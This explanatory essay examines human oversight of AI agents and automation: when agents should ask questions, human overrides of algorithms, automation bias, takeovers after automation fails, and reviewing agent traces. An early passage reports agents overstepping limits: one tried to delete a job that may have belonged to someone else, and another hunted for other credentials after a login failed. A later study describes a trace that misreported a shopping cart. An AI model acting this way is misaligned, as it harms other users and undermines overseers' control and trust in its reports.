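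In Anthropic's usage study from February 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. These figures don't show how many of the questions were necessary, or how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

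Anthropic's record of incidents includes several cases of the second kind. One user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. When a login failed, another agent started searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

A simple rule is that an agent should ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting the user. Suppose the agent is 95% sure which job the user wants deleted, and deleting the wrong one would destroy ten hours of a colleague's work. The expected loss is 30 minutes, so it's worth asking a question that takes the user two minutes. If the agent can't decide between two names for a file, and renaming it takes a minute, the expected loss is 30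 seconds, so the agent should choose one itself. An agent that considered only how unsure it was would do the opposite, deleting the job without asking and interrupting the user about the file name. The harm of interrupting should also include any effect on how carefully the user reads the next question.

The industrial definition of an alarm gives a second test, which is whether the user can act on the message. "I am now updating the settings" needs no answer and belongs in a log. In training, operators learn an alarm's probable cause, the action to take and what will happen if they do nothing. A good question from an agent would cover the same things. The agent might say that two jobs match, name the owner of each, ask which to cancel and add that both will keep running until the user replies. If one missing password causes twelve separate failures, the agent should ask for it once.

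Unlike a chemical plant, an agent can usually wait safely for an answer, but waiting works only if someone is there to reply. When Anthropic's Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit on blocks, it ends the process.

Asking the user is a poor safeguard when the agent is confidently wrong. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for one set aside for testing, and such an agent has no reason to ask. If it does ask, it may pass its mistake on to the user, who could easily approve "May I delete the test database?" even if the database holds the company's live data. The operators at Three Mile Island were misled in a similar way when the valve light showed only that the power was off and they inferred that the valve had closed. A safer question would include evidence the user can check, such as the database's address and when someone last used it.

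## Following or overruling a machine's advice

In decision support, the machine proposes an answer and a person decides whether to accept it, whereas an agent that asks which job to cancel leaves the answer to the user. For example, a program may recommend releasing a defendant or mark a possible tumour. People usually justify human review as a way to catch the machine's mistakes, but the reviewer will also sometimes overrule the machine when it is right. Her review therefore improves decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

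### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or simple formulas are better at predicting what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the terms of Meehl's contest. The expert and the formula get the same data. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, has a short list of possible answers. The one that is right more often over many cases wins. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

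The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in Illinois. Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared the formula with two prison psychiatrists. The formula was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole, and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for the first psychiatrist, and 80% and 51% for the second. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula had to make a prediction for everyone.

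Later reviews reached the same conclusion. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared 136 predictions and found formulas clearly more accurate in 46% and experts in under 6%, with little difference in the rest. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found the statistical method more accurate in 52% of 48 predictions and the expert in 10%. More recently, Viljoen and Goossens pooled 31 studies containing 45,673 judgments of whether someone would commit an offence, and found risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgment.

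Recht argues that this result follows almost directly from the rules of the contest. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will reoffend. Predicting that all 100 will reoffend is right 70 times. Now suppose a psychiatrist who has only the same records gets a good feeling about 20 of the men and predicts that they won't reoffend. She will be right for 6 of them and wrong for 14, so her total falls to 62. As long as the future resembles the past and only the average counts, she can beat the formula only if she knows something that isn't in the records.

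### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know relevant facts that a formula leaves out. In his best-known example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, because that is how often he goes. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it is right to ignore the formula.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests that facts of this kind are one reason people still make most high-stakes predictions. A program that predicts a patient's risk typically has only the structured data in the electronic record, while the doctor has also met the patient. But extra information alone doesn't make predictions more accurate. Suppose a friend of Glotz also predicts that Glotz will stay home whenever he has a cold, though colds don't affect his habits. If Glotz has a cold on 20 of 100 Fridays, the friend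 will be right on two of those 20, while the formula, which has no data on colds, will be right on 18.

The condition for a useful override can be written down for any decision with two options. Let w be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the person overrules, and f the share of the machine's correct answers that she overrules. Her review changes accuracy by

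w·h − (1 − w)·f

which is positive only if

h / f > (1 − w) / w

The right-hand side is the same ratio that set the best criterion for spotting dangerous actions when both kinds of mistake were equally bad. If one kind is worse than the other, the ratio is adjusted in the same way as it was for that criterion. The table shows how selective a person has to be if she catches half of the machine's errors.

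| Machine's accuracy | h / f must exceed | Most correct answers she can overrule without doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

Someone who overrules at random rejects wrong advice and right advice at the same rate (h equals f). This helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. With more than two options, the machine has to be wrong even more often, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee choosing the right one. So the person needs information the machine lacks and the ability to tell when that information matters.

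### Judges and risk scores

Bail decisions are a good test of both requirements. In many American courts a program scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge has the score, but she also sees the defendant and hears the lawyers.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that defendants detained by a strict judge resembled some released by a lenient one. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This measured only the judge's skill at choosing whom to release, so a preference for releasing more people did not count against a judge.

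On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges had about the same years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. That case was new information, but like Glotz's cold, it had little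 to do with the decision. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on motives is only suggestive.

Overrides by the officials who assess convicted offenders look no better. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight risk tools. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so guessing would score 0.5. Among offenders whose ratings an official changed, accuracy fell from 0.674 to 0.593 after the change, a loss of nearly half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

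Judges may also have little chance to improve their predictions, because a judge who detains someone never finds out whether it was necessary. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that in some laboratory studies where people predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm, participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback.

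### Automation bias

Judges can err by overruling good advice or by accepting bad advice. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias. It includes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which she follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters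 had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could have caught every mistake by glancing at the display.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

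Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses and those without it gave 83.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. People often cite the experiment as proof that the aid made students worse, but it did so only on those 12 events. If students had kept relying on the aid to the same extent, it would have lowered their overall score once it was wrong on more than about one event in five.

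The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Telling people that a machine makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check the gauges, especially when another task competes for their attention, as the moving target did here.

People may sometimes defer to a machine because its advice protects them from blame, rather than because their attention has lapsed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a rule under which bail judges got an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation changed what judges risked by their decisions. A judge whose released defendant commits a crime is presumably in less trouble if the program had recommended release. If so, judges could follow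 the program more often without believing it any more than before.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In trials, doctors have both followed bad advice from machines and overruled good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model improved doctors' reasoning about written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six cases each. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model therefore got little of the possible benefit, either because they asked it the wrong questions or because they didn't accept good answers.

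*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the reverse problem. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

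Doctors who got sound recommendations on all six cases scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who got flawed recommendations on three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the second group lost nothing on the three cases with sound advice, it lost an average of about 28 points on the other three. Across all six cases, the first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%.

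However, no group in this trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A doctor who ignored the model would also have scored below colleagues who saw correct answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. The harm therefore appears to be real, although the Pakistani trial can't show how large it is.

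### Better than whom?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most widely quoted summary of such experiments, pooled 106 of them published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

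The second result means that, on average, an organisation would have got better results by using either people or AI alone, whichever was better, but it would have needed to measure both to know which to use. Many people wrongly repeat the result as "humans with AI do worse than either alone", and a loosely worded sentence in the paper's discussion encourages this. The combination clearly beat people alone.

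The average also hides large differences. When the AI was better alone, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with the AI. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
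|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, and this judgment is the second requirement for a useful override.

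The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, theombination of person and machine did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27, but it did better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

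Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up two years later with *AutoAnalysis*, for which AI agents found, read and coded the literature on generative AI. In October the collection held 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so some coding errors may remain. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two sets of experiments that barely overlap.

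Peer-reviewed experiments also test older models than the ones people use today. As AI improves, it will more often outperform the person working with it, and in the 2024 analysis, a person's involvement lowered performance in such cases.

### Letting the machine assign the readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, the number of radiologists depended on a score from AI software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images, but the radiologists still made the decisions.

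Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
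|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

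The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was much worse than standard reading, and found that it was not. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, but the true rate with AI could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher than with standard reading. That whole range is below the 20% increase the researchers had set as the limit in advance. Because it includes both decreases and increases, the trial doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

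The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, the detection rates imply roughly 75 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer were found in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been noticed in that time. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment of some that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

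The MASAI trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. The AI also both allocated readers and marked the images, and either could have produced the gain. The trial does show that a machine can direct human attention in a high-stakes task, with little more than half the reading work and results at least about as good.

One reason may be that radiologists and the software miss different cancers. In the retrospective study of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. It also gave lower scores to about 13% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have had to catch those.

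### Explanations and judging first

To help people reject bad advice, designers often have the machine explain its advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

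Even a real gain wouldn't prove that explanations help people catch errors. If an explanation makes people accept more advice of every kind, and most of the advice is good, average performance will rise even though they also accept more bad advice. The review of medical education describes evidence that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and tried again, then saw its reasoning and tried a third time. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but the failure makes sense because a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis contains the same mistake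 as the diagnosis.

A signal from a separate source can do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the advice was wrong far more often than in normal practice, where the light would mostly be green and doctors might stop looking at it. But unlike an explanation, the traffic light gave doctors a reason to doubt a particular answer.

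The other common proposal is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. This keeps the machine's answer from influencing theirs, and any disagreement marks a case that deserves a second look. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that worked this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than conventional reading.

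That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging first, because the AI was also an extra reader. The haematology experiment gives a reason for caution, since its doctors answered once before seeing the model's diagnosis and were still vulnerable to its errors. How a disagreement is handled probably matters as much as judging first. If the person who disagreed makes the final decision alone, she can abandon a correct first answer or keep a wrong one. In ScreenTrustCAD, a disagreement led to a discussion instead.

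Another option is to combine separate judgments by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to know when to overrule the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and models for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models make different errors that partly cancel out. But all these arrangements require people to do the whole task themselves, which gives up the time that MASAI saved.

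### Reviewing an agent's work

Reviewing an AI agent's work, like reviewing a risk score, improves accuracy only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of the silent defects. At that rate, if 95% of an agent's programs are right, reviewers improve accuracy only if they break fewer than about 2% of the correct ones. That may be easy for a programmer who reruns the tests after each edit. If the agent improves until 99.5% of its programs are right, the limit falls to about 0.2%, so a reviewer who was useful with an earlier model could do harm with a better one while reviewing just as well as before.

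Approving an agent's dangerous command usually does far more harm than refusing a safe one, so a reviewer can reasonably refuse many harmless commands. But she still has to refuse a larger share of the dangerous commands than of the safe ones, because otherwise her reviews only slow the agent down.

When a user knows something that her agent doesn't, it is usually about her own situation. She may know that a colleague is showing the website to a client this afternoon, or that the folder named "old" holds the only copy of a contract. But she may know less than the agent about whether a program in an unfamiliar language is correct. The developer who shipped a feature in Go without being able to judge the code had no extra information that would have justified overruling the agent.

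A user in that position can still get independent evidence. She can run the program on an example whose answer she knows, or open the page and try to log in. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe it wrongly too. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode for a similar reason. According to the review of medical education, people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check, so showing a working preview beside the agent's code may improve review more than adding a longer justification.

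There are reasons to involve a person besides accuracy. How many defendants to release depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Angelova and colleagues left that choice to the judges by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Similarly, if an agent offers two designs for a home page, the right one is whichever the user prefers, so she can't be wrong about it in the way a judge can be wrong about a defendant. Some laws also give people a right to a human decision.

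Where there is a right answer, Meehl's advice was to let the expert use whatever he notices and then "check up on him actuarially". A company can check its reviewers this way by recording what the agent proposed and what the reviewer decided, then having someone examine a random sample of both approvals and refusals. The company can check refusals more easily than a court can, because engineers can often run a refused command in a copy of the system, whereas a court cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

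## Understanding and taking over work already under way

A person who rejects a program's recommendation can go back to the same facts and decide again. Taking over a half-finished job is harder, because the person needs to know what the automation has already changed before she can safely do anything else.

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to merge two customer lists, then goes to serve a customer. Forty minutes later the agent stops with an error. The old lists held 10,000 names in total, and the new one holds 6,000. She could run the job again, delete the old lists or fix the new one by hand, and any of these could be a mistake, depending on what the agent did while she was away.

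### The out-of-the-loop problem

Engineering psychologists call the difficulty of taking over from automation the out-of-the-loop performance problem. While the automation works, the supervisor's attention moves to something else. The process keeps changing, so her understanding of it goes out of date without her noticing. When the automation fails or reaches a situation it can't handle, she has to diagnose what is happening before she can act. A person steering by hand rarely has this problem, because each correction shows her how the machine is responding.

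What the supervisor has lost is situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which the shop owner needs in this order:

- Perception is knowing the present state of things. She sees that the new list has 6,000 names.
- Comprehension is knowing what that state means. She realises that the agent stopped partway and that 4,000 customers are missing.
- Projection is knowing what will happen next. She foresees that the newsletter due out at six o'clock will reach only 6,000 people.

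If she wrongly assumes that the 4,000 missing entries were duplicates the agent removed, she may delete the old lists, which hold the only record of those customers.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

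The people in this experiment had no second task, so other work can't have distracted them. The result contrasts with the flight simulator study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people caught the automation's failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do. Fewer distractions may help a supervisor notice a failure without helping her much to understand the situation it leaves behind.

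### Better routine work, worse takeovers

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work within a stage or covered later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a correlation that would be +1 if every increase in automation raised the measure, −1 if every increase lowered it, and 0 if there was no pattern.

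| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make takeovers worse. The result for situation awareness is less certain than the average suggests, because five experiments found a loss, four no effect and two a gain. The fall in workload could be due to chance. The method recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, so the correlations don't measure how much worse the takeovers were.

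The harm seemed greatest when the automation began choosing actions instead of only analysing information. In experiments that compared the two, this shift had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure, but only two experiments supplied that figure. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers who are seriously worried about takeovers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no moderate level of automation that brought the benefits without drawbacks.

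Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these results may not apply to skilled work. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Only one of the few with professionals measured how well they took over after a failure. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference to them. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator had better situation awareness with more automation.

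The objection is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a power station, but it is weaker for AI agents, because many people give an agent work they couldn't do themselves. The developer who shipped a feature in an unfamiliar language was closer to a student with a few hours' training than to a licensed operator.

Better displays can reduce the harm. In a driving simulator, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee (2007) gave drivers a continuous picture of what an automatic cruise control was doing, including how fast the car was closing on the one ahead. Drivers with this display braked sooner when the cruise control couldn't brake hard enough. Onnasch and colleagues looked for a similar benefit across their 18 experiments and found none, but they thought they had too few experiments to rule one out.

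### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit with the autopilot on. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, gives the times from which this table counts:

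| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | One of the speed displays becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
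| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and within seconds the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 12 s | The pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. One co-pilot took over immediately and the other identified the loss of the speed readings within seconds, but neither ever mentioned the stall warning. The BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may have mistaken the noise and shaking of the stall for signs that the aircraft was flying too fast.

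The pilots had plenty of reasons to doubt the stall warning. Another alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning returned. Guidance bars had just reappeared on the main display and were pointing slightly nose-up. Later, the warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Lowering the nose restored the readings and brought the warning back, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

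The captain was the most like a person called back to an agent's work. He could see the instruments but had missed the previous minute and a half. The aircraft was still near its cruising altitude, and his colleagues told him only that they had lost control and had "tried everything". According to the BEA, he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but the situation was too urgent.

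The BEA also found contributing weaknesses in the pilots' training and in their understanding of high-altitude flight, and a crew who had been flying by hand might have misread the same signals. Still, the accident shows that a person can take over immediately, have minutes to respond, and never work out what is happening.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

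The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) adds that the software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and Smart Cities Dive reports when the software detected the emergency.

| Time before impact | The car's software | The operator |
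|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down at the centre console |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | Changes the classification several times and fails to predict her path | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises that a collision is imminent | Is still looking down |
| About 1 s | Does not brake hard, because the design leaves emergencies to the operator | Looks up |
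| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer |

The operator took about a second to begin steering after she looked up. If she had been watching the road and reacted as quickly when the software first detected Herzberg, she would have had more than four seconds left before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface. But the final report found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and it blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Even if her explanation was untrue, it raises a design problem, because an operator who conscientiously reads a screen inside the car isn't looking at the road.

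The software changed its classification several times before it recognised the emergency, a sign that it couldn't identify what was ahead. An alert at the first change might have made the operator look up in time. But if the software often reclassified harmless objects, most such alerts would have been false, and she might have learned to ignore them.

In Tempe the operator didn't see the hazard until it was too late, whereas the Air France crew had the information and misunderstood it. An alert can help a supervisor notice a problem without helping her understand it. A user can usually pause an AI agent, which gives her time that neither the pilots nor the operator had. But pausing the agent doesn't stop everything it has set in motion, so the shop owner's newsletter will still go out at six.

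### What people miss in an agent's record

Most agents keep a trace, a running record of their steps, often with explanations and screenshots. In principle, a user who has been away can read it and catch up. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of twelve people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser.

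In one task, users asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In another task, the trace recorded that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The user believed the trace, though the cart in the browser held only two.

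The researchers then tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. People identified only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. Still, people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price from the right website.

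For the last study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages.

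| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but people didn't catch any more errors. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, and when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right. With only twelve participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The time saving could be zero, and the rise in confidence could be close to zero. Participants could also use the web freely and often redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

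Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the green ticks contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the display's contents by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. The new display organised the agent's account better, but users needed separate evidence to discover errors in it.

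### Checks that don't reveal the fault

Evidence was also what most people lacked in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The programmers failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects, which the supplied tests didn't catch, and were mostly confident in the faulty code. They had usually done some checking. The researchers traced where each failure occurred:

| What the programmer did | Failures |
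|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In most of these cases, the programmer never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. To think of the refund test, a programmer has to ask how this particular program could be wrong.

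People can improve at this, at least for a while. The programmers resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice with the tasks may account for part of the gain. Their average confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure had a briefer effect, which seemed to fade after one correct task, though that finding is based on only six people. If the pattern is real, a warning at the start of a handover may make someone careful with the first item but wear off by the third.

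Activity was a poor sign of careful review. Programmers who resolved a defect spent 62% of their task time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. A company that judged reviewers by how busy they looked could reward those who miss defects.

### What a handover display should show

When the shop owner comes back to her half-merged lists, a message that the agent has "completed 14 of 20 steps" gives her none of the three levels of situation awareness. A more useful display would show:

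- the number of names in each list, counted from the files themselves and not taken from the agent's account
- what has changed since she last looked, in order, including anything the agent tried and abandoned
- what the agent assumed or couldn't find, such as treating two people with one email address as the same customer
- which checks have run, what they found and what nobody has checked
- what will happen if she does nothing, by when, and which changes she can still undo

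The count from the files would have helped the user with the shopping cart. The Air France captain lacked a record of changes, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for one when the agent revised its plan. Participants in the second study wanted to know when the agent had failed to find something. A total in dollars looks equally certain whether or not the agent guessed part of it, but a user who reads "No youth price found, so this is an estimate" knows where to look.

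The display also has to be short. Participants found even the improved version overwhelming, and several preferred an overview with details they could open. The most urgent item, which for the shop owner is the newsletter, should come first. She can postpone it and then take as long as she needs with the lists.

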